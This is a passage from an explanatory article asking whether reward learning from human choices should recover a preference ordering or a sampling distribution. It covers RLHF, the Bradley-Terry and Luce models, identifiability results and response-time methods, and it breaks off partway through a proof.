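# Should reward learning from human choices recover a preference ordering or a sampling process?

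## How a reward is learned from human choices

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods for training a system towards a goal that nobody has written down. Developers collect evidence of what people do or choose, fit a numerical score called the reward to that evidence, and then train the system to score well. Roboticists developed these methods for tasks such as driving, where good performance is easy to recognise but hard to specify. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use them to make answers more helpful.

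People do not choose consistently, and a hundred people shown the same two answers will often split their votes. Any method that turns votes into a reward has to assume something about what a split vote means. The usual assumption is that people have a ranking of the options from better to worse, and their votes are noisy evidence of it. A rival account treats each choice as a draw from a probability distribution, which may give some options a higher probability for reasons that have little to do with their merit. The dispute over whether a trained system should recover the ranking or the distribution is partly about human psychology and partly about what developers ought to want.

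### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program uses a given reward to learn how to act. It tries actions, receives a number as the reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the total. The policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action available in a given situation. The reward is easy to supply in a video game because the game already has a score.

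Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is useful for tasks like driving, where a driver balances several aims at once and hardly anyone could write down how much weight each should get. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore models the expert as maximising an unknown reward, built as a weighted sum of known features, and tries to recover that reward from demonstrations. In a narrower example from Arora and Doshi (2021), a researcher could use recorded paths of cars at a motorway entry ramp to learn how a typical driver weighs safety against speed when approaching a difficult merge.

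In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) distinguish inverse reinforcement learning from imitation learning. Imitation learning copies the expert's behaviour directly, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would lead a system maximising it to behave as the expert did.

Many rewards pass that test. For example, a reward of zero for every action makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell treated this ambiguity as the central difficulty, and proposed choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as much as possible from inferior ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, so more data of the same kind would not help. The reward that the method returns depends partly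 on what the researcher assumed about the person being observed.

### Reward modelling

People can judge some behaviour that they cannot demonstrate. For example, a person cannot easily steer a many-jointed, non-human robot through a backflip, but can tell a good backflip from a bad one. Reward modelling therefore uses people's comparisons of behaviour instead of the demonstrations that inverse reinforcement learning requires.

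Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern with three processes that run side by side:

1. A policy acts in a simulated environment and produces stretches of behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, or marks them as equally good or impossible to compare.
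3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the judgments collected so far. Its scores then serve as the reward on which the policy trains.

Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so the experiments with real feedback needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the team saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

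For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the missing component, as Sun and van der Schaar describe it, is the reward. To supply it, developers sample two answers to the same question and ask a person which is better. According to *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on RLHF, the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a whole answer. Developers then freeze the reward model and adjust the policy so that its answers score higher, with a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model but relies on the same assumption about how choices arise.

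Writers disagree about whether RLHF is a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. Sun and van der Schaar say it is, because it infers an objective from human feedback. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, groups RLHF with methods for computing good policies and leaves methods for inferring preferences from behaviour to a companion survey. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, calls the two highly related but says the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which he attributes to RLHF's origins in engineering.

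In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set. In a comparison, the set has two members and the person sees both. In a demonstration, it contains every course of action the person could have taken, and the researcher has to guess what those were, sometimes wrongly. They apply the same rule to both, that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward. An assumption about what choices reveal therefore carries over from one method to the other.

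Reward learning relies less on human choices than it once did. In mathematics, a program can check which of two answers is correct and label the pair. Elsewhere, a second language model often chooses between the answers, in some schemes guided by a written list of principles. Rawat observes that the preferences in the training data then come from whatever did the labelling rather than from a sample of people. Human comparisons are still used, however. *Preference Data*, a chapter by Lambert that describes practice as of 2026, reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. Chat applications also show ordinary users two answers and record which one they pick. Some companies train on those picks, and others use them only to evaluate models. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and no open model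 has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

The rule that links scores to choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

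If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents it as part of the standard framework.

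To fit the scores, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss. Write $y = 1$ if the person chose A and $y = 0$ if the person chose B. The loss for that comparison is

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \text{ over } B) + (1 - y)\log P(B \text{ over } A)\,\big]$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice, so a confident but wrong prediction produces a very large loss.

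Minimising this loss fits the reward model to the proportion of votes, not just to the winner. Suppose two people in three choose A over B. If the reward model scores the answers equally, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 3, it ranks the answers correctly, but the average loss rises to 1.05 because a third of the votes went against a near-certain prediction. The loss is lowest, at 0.64, when A leads by 0.69, which is the lead that makes the predicted probability of choosing A two in three.

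The size of the gap between two scores therefore reflects how often people pick one answer over the other, but usually not how strongly they prefer it. Some laboratories have let raters grade the strength of their preference, in one early case on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers then reduced the grades to a binary signal to train the reward model. Meta's Llama 2 was a partial exception, with an extra term in the loss for strongly preferred answers. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 when the gains from it shrank.

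Bradley and Terry's 1952 method estimates a separate number for each item, whereas a modern reward model computes the number from the text of the answer, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as replacing classical estimation with regression. Both methods link scores to choices in the same way, and an example with three answers is enough to show what that link implies.

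### Three answers

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and people's choices follow the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In an equivalent form of the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing one answer over another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. The score in the earlier formula is the logarithm of this weight.

| Pair | Calculation | Share choosing the first | Lead in log-score |
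|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) | 67% | 0.69 |
| B over C | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) | 75% | 1.10 |
| A over C | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) | 86% | 1.79 |

With enough comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them would arrive at these leads, whatever the story behind the votes.

A reader can interpret the table in three ways. The first is as a preference ordering, which ranks A above B and B above C but doesn't show how much better each one is. The second is as a utility, which assigns higher numbers to better options. The utilities 3, 2, 1 and the utilities 100, 2, 1 express the same ordering, and we need a further theory to tell whether the larger gap in the second set means anything. The log-scores are also a utility if the answers people choose more often really are better. The third is as a set of sampling propensities, which are the probabilities that a person would produce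 or pick each option. On this reading, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the facts about people, and the ranking merely follows from them.

These figures could mean that A is best or that A should come up 60% of the time. Suppose a thousand users ask a trained system the question. If the votes are noisy evidence that A is the best answer, the system should give A every time, because the third of raters who chose B over A made a mistake it has no reason to reproduce. If the votes are draws from a distribution the system should match, it should give A about 600 times, B about 300 and C about 100. This second reading also leaves open whether A is better than B, since people might favour A because its wording is familiar.

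The pairwise comparisons in the table determine only the ratio of the weights, 6 to 3 to 1. The 60% figure for A also assumes that this ratio holds when a person chooses among all three answers, or has to come up with an answer unaided.

The paper by Christiano and colleagues that set the pattern for reward modelling uses both an ordering and choice probabilities. They define success by saying that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers the clip with the higher total reward whenever the totals differ. This describes an ordering, since it doesn't allow the person to prefer one clip on some occasions and the other on the rest. To fit the reward model, they use Bradley-Terry probabilities and also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters still make some mistakes however much the clips differ in total reward.

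## Choices as noisy signs of a hidden preference ordering

Christiano and colleagues attributed inconsistent answers to error, so they could fit choice probabilities while keeping a fixed ordering. Economists use a general version of this idea called the random utility model. Each option has a fixed utility. Every time a person chooses, noise adds a random amount to each utility, and the person picks the option with the higher total. If A has a utility of 3 and B has a utility of 2, the person picks A unless the noise favours B by more than 1.

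Only the difference between the two totals affects the choice. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018), a working paper in economics, therefore defines the model by the distribution of that difference and requires its average to equal the gap between the two fixed utilities. A is then better than B in the hidden ordering if A's total is higher on average, even if B's is sometimes higher. The noise could be error in perceiving the options, passing changes of taste, or differences between people that the researcher can't observe. In the last case, the fixed utility is an average over a population, and perhaps nobody in the population holds it.

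### From random noise to Bradley-Terry

A random utility model makes no predictions until somebody specifies the noise. Suppose the noise on each option is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a draw below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $d$ for the utility of A minus the utility of B. If A's draw is $t$, the person picks A as long as B's draw is below $t + d$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. To get the overall probability of choosing A, average this over every value $t$ could take, weighting by the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$. The substitution $s = e^{-t}$ makes the integral easy:

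$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\, e^{-e^{-t}}\, e^{-e^{-(t+d)}}\, dt = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-s(1+e^{-d})}\, ds = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with utilities in place of scores. On this account, a reward model fitted to enough votes recovers the hidden utilities. They still have no natural zero, and they are measured in units of the noise. If the noise were twice as large, the same votes would imply utility gaps twice as wide.

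The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a version with Gaussian noise in 1927. If each option's noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of choosing A is $\Phi(d/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two versions are hard to tell apart when the options are close. In the earlier example, 67% of people chose A over B and 75% chose B over C. From those figures, Bradley-Terry predicts that 85.7% will choose A over C, and Thurstone's model predicts 86.5%. It would take several thousand votes on that pair to separate them. The predictions differ more for lopsided pairs. If 95% choose A over B and 95% choose B over C, Bradley-Terry predicts that about one person in 360 will choose C over A, while Thurstone's model predicts one in 2,000. Votes on pairs where nearly everyone agrees would therefore settle which noise is right.

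### Boltzmann rationality and maximum entropy

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same rule under the name of Boltzmann rationality. In the form Jeon and colleagues give, the probability of choosing option $c$ from a set $C$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. With two options the formula is Bradley-Terry with every reward multiplied by $\beta$, so tripling $\beta$ has the same effect as tripling the gap. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the person always takes the best option, and each choice tells the researcher only that its reward was at least as high as that of everything else in the set.

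Adding Gumbel noise to the utilities gives this formula for choice sets of any size, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. But Jeon and colleagues derive it without any noise in the utilities. They assume a person accepts any average reward within some margin of the best and otherwise chooses as unpredictably as possible. A wider margin gives a lower $\beta$. So a good fit to the formula is not evidence that people consult a fixed utility and misread it.

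Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived an exponential rule in yet another way in 2008, with a method called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the averages in a driver's recorded journeys, such as the miles of motorway per trip. The method selects the distribution with the highest entropy, which adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages. When each of the driver's actions has only one possible result, that distribution gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features, and the researcher interprets the weights as the driver's reward.

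The preferences a researcher infers depend on whether the exponential rule is applied to whole routes or to single decisions. For example, a left turn at a junction might lead to one route and a right turn to two, all three equally good. If the rule applies to whole routes, each gets a third of the traffic, so two-thirds of drivers turn right. If drivers instead apply it at the junction, judging each turn by the best route it leads to, half turn right. A researcher who assumed drivers chose the second way, but saw two-thirds turn right, would infer that the right-hand routes were better.

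### Other behaviour as choice

Once a formula describes how people choose, almost anything a person does can be treated as a choice. To do this, Jeon and colleagues need the set of options the person had and a "grounding" that translates each option into behaviour by the robot, since the reward applies only to that behaviour. Suppose somebody switches a robot off when the only other option was to do nothing. Switching it off translates into what the robot had done so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing translates into the robot carrying on as planned. The robot can then compare these two courses of action as if the person had watched clips of both.

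The same treatment covers a push on a robot's arm, which becomes a choice among all the pushes the person could have given. An instruction such as "Do not go over the water" becomes a choice among sentences, each represented as a uniform distribution over the behaviours that comply with it. A reward function that a designer writes by hand becomes a choice among possible reward functions, which the learner judges by the behaviour each would produce. Jeon and colleagues also include the state of a room before the robot arrives. If shoes stand in a neat row by the door, someone presumably chose to line them up rather than leave them scattered.

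Each extension needs a further assumption about what the person was evaluating, and this is a problem even for ordinary comparisons of clips. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot searching a grid for treasure, with a reward of −1 for every step. Clip A shows one step to the left, for a total reward of −1, and clip B has a total reward of −2. The usual method adds up the reward within each clip, so it predicts a preference for A. But the person's choice reflects a belief about what happens after the clip ends. Someone who thinks the left side is a dead end will sensibly prefer B, while someone who thinks the grid wraps round to the treasure will prefer A.

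A learner can instead score each step by how far it falls short of the best available move. But if the person wrongly believes that the grid wraps round, a learner that knows it doesn't will mistake this error for a preference for the left-hand edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead add the person's own estimate of the reward still to come to each clip's reward, and learn the two together. They prove that, under two axioms about how preferences between clips relate to preferences over the whole future, this separates what a person wants from what the person believes, even if the beliefs are wrong.

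### What each kind of data can identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much about the reward would remain unknown even if the assumed model of choice were exactly right and the data were unlimited. They find every change to the reward that would leave the data the same, because no amount of such data could rule those changes out.

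Noise helps the researcher estimate the gap between two utilities, because the size of the gap affects how often people make mistakes. In the earlier example, the utilities were 3, 2, 1 in one case and 100, 2, 1 in the other. If people never made mistakes, they would always choose the first option over the second in both cases, and their choices would reveal only the ranking. With Gumbel noise, they would choose the first option 73% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second. Skalse and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann-noisy comparisons are less ambiguous than perfect ones, but that this depends very heavily on the precise structure of the noise. The researcher also has to know $\beta$, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

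| Unlimited data of this kind | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations that are always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible results of one action |
| Comparisons of clips with Boltzmann noise of known strength | Rewards for impossible events |
| Comparisons of clips without noise | Always the overall scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
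| Noise-free choices between gambles over whole courses of action | The overall scale; potential shaping with the same value at every starting point; rewards for events that can't be reached |

Potential shaping adds a bonus for reaching a state and takes it back on leaving, adjusted for any discounting of later rewards. The bonuses cancel out, so they don't change which action is best. Noisy comparisons of clips can still distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, because Skalse and colleagues allow clips of any length, including an empty clip with a reward of exactly zero, which anchors the scale. Two chatbot answers to the same question provide no such anchor.

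Whether the missing information matters depends on what the system will do. A system that just has to give the best of three answers needs only the ranking. But suppose it must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble between the best and worst. If the utilities are 3, 2 and 1, the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as the middle outcome. If they are 100, 2 and 1, the ranking is unchanged but the gamble is worth 50.5. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but that noise-free comparisons are an exception for this reason.

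A change of environment is harder to deal with. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 5 for X and 5 for Y produce the same demonstrations as rewards of 10 for X and 0 for Y, because both average 5. If the system later operates where the action always leads to Y, the action's reward is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second, and the original demonstrations don't determine which is correct.

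Mistakes are just as informative when people are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of learner. The first can make mistakes of any form, as long as they become negligible on average over time. An observer can work out the best action from this learner's behavior, but the paper proves that no method can reliably recover the sizes of the rewards. The second learner's reward estimates gradually become accurate, but it keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule, so its errors have a known form. An observer can therefore recover its rewards, once their total is fixed by convention, by counting how often it takes each action and inverting the formula.

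All of these results assume that the model of choice is correct. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational, and leave the consequences to future work. A wrong model of the noise often distorts only the gaps between options and leaves their ranking intact, but this isn't guaranteed.

### How the wrong noise reverses a ranking

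Suppose A is better than B by 1 on average. A quarter of the time, noise adds 6 to this difference, putting A ahead by 7. The rest of the time it subtracts 2, putting B ahead by 1. The noise averages zero, since $0.25 \times 6 - 0.75 \times 2 = 0$, so A is still better on average, but the person chooses B 75% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices puts B ahead by 1.10, and more data will only reduce the uncertainty in that estimate.

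Without an assumption about the noise, choice probabilities reveal no preference between any two options, a general result that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe as well known to specialists. The 75% figure measures how often the difference favors B, but not how large the difference is in either direction, and the average depends on both frequency and size.

This result is less of a problem for ordinary practice than it seems. If the noise on A and the noise on B are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the noise in the difference is symmetric because the two draws are interchangeable. With symmetric noise, the option chosen more often is always the better one. A researcher who assumes Gumbel noise when it is actually Gaussian will get the gaps somewhat wrong, but the majority in each pair will still choose the better option. The example above requires noise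 that is distributed differently for each option. A might be a long technical answer that a rater finds slightly worse than B on most days but enormously useful on days when there is time to read it properly. Some pairs of answers are probably like this, though we can't tell from the example how many. Systematic bias, which pushes choices in one direction even on average, is a separate problem because the model assumes there is none.

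One can also object that A is not "really" better here. The person would prefer B on three days out of four, and B would rank first if "better" meant having the higher typical value rather than the higher average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply briefly that the average corresponds to the fixed utility and that other summaries have no obvious relevance to revealed preference. This reply is persuasive if the noise is misperception of some fixed value, but weaker if the noise is changing taste, as one of their own examples shows.

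In that example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Their attitude to risk varies between occasions, so they choose the sure payment 60% of the time. But the gamble's average utility is higher by about 0.05, so an analyst who assumed symmetric noise would infer the wrong preference. This calculation holds the utility of receiving 1 constant across occasions. If we instead hold the utility of receiving 20 constant, every choice stays the same, but the sure payment's average utility is now higher by about 0.05. So when tastes change, average utility depends on how we compare the size of a gain across moods, and choices alone don't determine that comparison.

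### Response times

The time a person takes to choose is some evidence of the size of the gap between the options, because people decide faster when options are further apart. This holds even when people are asked which of two numbers is larger. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can reveal a preference without any assumption about the shape of the noise, as long as a larger realised difference produces a faster choice.

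Their test records how long each of many choices between A and B takes, then counts how many choices of each option have been made by each point in time. If A's count is never behind B's, then A is at least as good as B. A could be chosen more often and still be worse only if the occasional choices of B came from very large differences in B's favor. Such differences would produce very fast choices, so B would take an early lead in the count.

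In the skewed example, suppose the time a choice takes, in seconds, is 7 divided by the size of the difference. Choices of A then take 1 second and choices of B take 7. Out of 100 choices, A leads by 25 to 0 after the first second, and B leads by 75 to 25 at the end. Neither leads throughout, so the test is inconclusive. This stops the researcher from concluding that B is better, but the test can't identify A, because it can never confirm an option that people choose less than half the time. A researcher who knew the 7-second rule could infer differences of 7 and 1 from the times, then average them to get the correct gap, $0.25 \times 7 - 0.75 \times 1 = 1$.

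If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank options that nobody has compared with each other. Suppose people choose Z over X 60% of the time and Z over Y 80% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a researcher can rank X and Y by comparing one percentile of the response times from each contest, using only the cases where people chose Z. The percentile is the share of choices against Z divided by the share for Z, which gives the 67th for X and the 25th for Y. If the 67th percentile time in the contest with X is longer than the 25th percentile time in the contest with Y, Z's lead over X is smaller than its lead over Y, so X is better than Y. Comparing average response times would not be reliable.

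### Response times in reward learning

Researchers have begun to use response times to train reward models, mostly by assuming a specific link between time and utility. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap, and the person chooses when the walk reaches one of two boundaries. The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and the boundaries are one unit from the start, the utility gap equals the average choice divided by the average time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this property to train reward models.

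Response times help most where votes are nearly unanimous. In this model, people choose A 98.2% of the time when the gap is 2 and 99.8% of the time when it is 3, so it takes many votes to tell the two gaps apart. But the average response time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33 units. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for rewards built as a weighted sum of features, the error from using votes alone grows exponentially with the size of the true reward, but grows far more slowly when response times are included. Their method beat the standard one on synthetic data and on an image-preference task. They assume that everyone shares the same reward.

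Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, drop that assumption. They let each anonymous labeller have a different utility gap and estimate the average. Suppose a quarter of labellers favour A by 7 and the rest favour B by 1. With boundaries at one unit, about two-thirds of the votes go to B, and a model trained on votes alone will rank B first. Their estimator weights each vote according to how long it took. With enough data, it would converge on the true average, a lead of 1 for A, even if each person voted only once. It assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. In tests on synthetic data and on people's choices between payments at different dates, the estimator performed as well as a version that was given this amount in advance, while the estimate from choices alone stopped improving at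 a fixed level of error.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to adapt a reward model to a new person from a few examples, without retraining. They present adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified single-layer transformer with linear attention, which can't undo the nonlinear relationship between a person's rewards and choices. A more flexible model might be able to adapt from choices alone, since under Bradley-Terry a person's choice probabilities already determine the differences in reward between options.

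*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) takes a more cautious approach that avoids any formula for response time. It assumes only that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. The method ranks each group's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. On simulated data, it needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as a Bradley-Terry model to reach the same accuracy. The experiment with language models used agreement between annotators instead of response times, so it doesn't show how well response times would work for text.

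That remains largely untested because, as Echenique and colleagues note, the standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times. Text also makes the times harder to interpret. A rater may be slow because the answers are long, and Sawarni and colleagues accept that the time a rater takes before starting to weigh the answers can vary with the text. Impulsive choices, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention as a complication, are a more basic problem. If a rater quickly picks an answer because it looks familiar, all of these methods will count the speed as a sign of strong preference.

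## Choices as draws from a probability distribution

The sampling account starts with a probability distribution over the options and treats each choice as a draw from it. There may then be no worse answer, and a person who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday need not have made a mistake on either day. The random utility model instead explains a vote for the worse answer as the effect of noise.

Luce's choice rule, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, turns this idea into a formula. Each option $x$ has a positive weight $w(x)$, and a person choosing from a set $S$ picks $x$ with probability

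$$P(x \text{ from } S) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{x' \in S} w(x')}$$

For two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model in its weight form. Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can rescale the weights of all possible options to add up to 1. The rescaled weights are the implicit preference distribution, written $p^*(x)$. In the earlier example they are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. A person choosing between A and B behaves as if drawing from the full distribution and drawing again whenever C comes up, which gives A a probability of 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%.

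Any list of positive numbers can be rescaled in this way, so choices that fit Luce's rule don't show that people have a distribution in mind and draw from it. The weights could just as well be exponentials of utilities. Psychologists have run a better test, which uses a distribution that the researcher already knows.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo with people

Statisticians often need samples from a distribution that they can't sample directly. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms for this purpose. The algorithm moves from one option to another by a random rule that depends only on the current option, and after enough moves it visits each option as often as the target distribution requires. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, noticed that one step of such an algorithm looks like a question in a psychology experiment, and gave that step to a person:

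1. The computer starts with any object, such as a drawing of a fish of a certain height.
2. It proposes a variation on that object. The chance of proposing $y$ from $x$ must equal the chance of proposing $x$ from $y$.
3. The person sees both objects, without being told which is which, and answers a question such as "Which fish came from the fish farm?"
4. The object that the person picks becomes the current one, and the computer returns to step 2.

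In the ordinary algorithm, the computer makes the choice in step 3. It can validly use the Barker acceptance function, which moves from $x$ to $y$ with probability $\pi(y)/(\pi(y)+\pi(x))$, where $\pi$ is the target distribution. This is Luce's rule for a choice between two options. So if a person makes the choices instead and follows Luce's rule, the chain converges to that person's distribution, and the researcher doesn't need to know the distribution beforehand.

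The three-answer example shows why. Imagine 1,000 chains, with 600 currently at A, 300 at B and 100 at C, and suppose the computer is equally likely to propose either of the other two answers. Of the 600 chains at A, 300 receive B as the proposal, and the person picks B in a third of those cases, so 100 chains move from A to B. Of the 300 chains at B, 150 receive A, and the person picks A in two-thirds of those cases, so 100 chains move back. The traffic between the other pairs balances too, and the totals stay at 600, 300 and 100. In general, the flow from $x$ to $y$ is proportional to

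$$p(x) \cdot \frac{p(y)}{p(x)+p(y)}$$

which stays the same if $x$ and $y$ swap places. Chains that start with different proportions drift towards these ones, provided that the proposals can eventually reach every option.

Sanborn and Griffiths also give a reason to expect Luce's rule in this task. Suppose a person knows that exactly one of the two fish came from the farm, has no prior reason to favour either, and thinks both heights are about equally likely for a fish from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the probability that fish $x$ is the farmed one is $p(x)/(p(x)+p(y))$, where $p$ is the distribution of heights on the farm. If the person picks $x$ with that probability, which psychologists call probability matching, their choices follow Luce's rule.

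It isn't obvious why anyone would match their choices to their probabilities. A person who is 70% sure that $x$ came from the farm would be right 70% of the time by always picking $x$, but only 58% of the time by matching, since $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. Sanborn and Griffiths acknowledge that people's choices are often more consistent than matching predicts.

In a test of the method, fifty participants first learned a distribution of fish heights by guessing whether each fish was farmed or from the ocean, with feedback after each guess. Ocean fish were equally likely to have any height within a range. The heights of farmed fish followed a bell curve with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm, depending on the group. Each participant then made the choices for three chains with widely separated starting heights.

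The chains recovered the means well. The standard deviations were in the right order but tended to be too large. These results exclude ten participants, eight of them because their chains never crossed, which Sanborn and Griffiths took as a sign that the chains hadn't converged. Excluding them is reasonable, but it removes people for whom the method may have failed.

Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, then studied categories that people had learned outside the laboratory. For each of four animals (giraffes, horses, cats and dogs), eight participants made 999 choices between stick figures defined by nine measurements, such as neck length and head angle. The average figures from the chains tended to resemble the animals. Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2023), in *Exploring human representations of facial affect by integrating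 a deep generative model*, report a later version of the method, for facial expressions, that needs fewer than 150 trials from each person.

These experiments support the sampling account for questions about categories, such as which fish came from the farm. Those questions are about probability, and the participants had learned the relevant probabilities. But when raters judge which answer is better, it isn't clear what distribution they would be drawing from.

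### Sampling and noisy maximisation give the same chain

In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) wanted to apply the method to qualities such as the pleasantness of a chord, where there is no category for an object to come from. They also wanted to avoid assuming that people match probabilities. They therefore modelled people as maximising a noisy utility.

This is the random utility model with Gumbel noise, and $\gamma$ plays the part of $\beta$ in Boltzmann rationality, so a larger $\gamma$ means less noise. If the fixed utility $\ell$ of an object is the logarithm of its probability under the category, the probability of picking option 1 over option 2 is

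$$\frac{p_1^{\gamma}}{p_1^{\gamma}+p_2^{\gamma}}$$

This is again the Barker acceptance function, and the chain settles on a distribution proportional to $p^\gamma$. For chords, where no category distribution exists, the chain visits each chord in proportion to $e^{\gamma \ell}$. With $\gamma = 1$, a person who always tries to pick the better option but misjudges it produces the same chain as a person who matches probabilities, so running the chain for longer wouldn't reveal which of them made the choices.

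The match is exact only for Gumbel noise, but Harrison and colleagues expect the chain to explore the options in much the same way with Gaussian noise.

Their own method replaces the choice between two objects with a slider. The participant adjusts one feature of an object at a time, such as the lightness of a colour, to fit a word such as "lavender". Other participants rated colours from the slider method as better matches for the words than colours from pairwise choice. Averaging ten people's slider settings at each step raised the ratings further.

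Averaging answers cancels noise, which has the same effect as raising $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the chain spends more time near the options with the highest utility, and in the limit it maximises utility instead of sampling. The same participants answering the same question can therefore produce a spread of colours or something close to a single best colour, depending on how the researcher combines their answers. Colours near the peak naturally get higher ratings of fit, so a high rating isn't evidence that a chain has reproduced the full distribution. Harrison and colleagues ran a follow-up to account for this, and the slider method kept its advantage.

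### The distribution inside a reward model

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) apply the sampling account to the reward models used for chatbots. They prove that if raters follow Luce's rule, ordinary reward modelling estimates their implicit preference distribution, even if the developer intended to estimate a utility.

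Suppose $p^*$ gives every option in a set a positive probability, choices between pairs follow Luce's rule with $p^*$ as the weights, and every pair has some chance of coming up for comparison. Then the expected Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

$$e^{r(x)} \propto p^*(x) \quad \text{for every option } x$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward model's score. The proof has three steps:

1. The cross-entropy loss equals a part that the reward model can't change, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the reward model predicts the correct probability for every pair.
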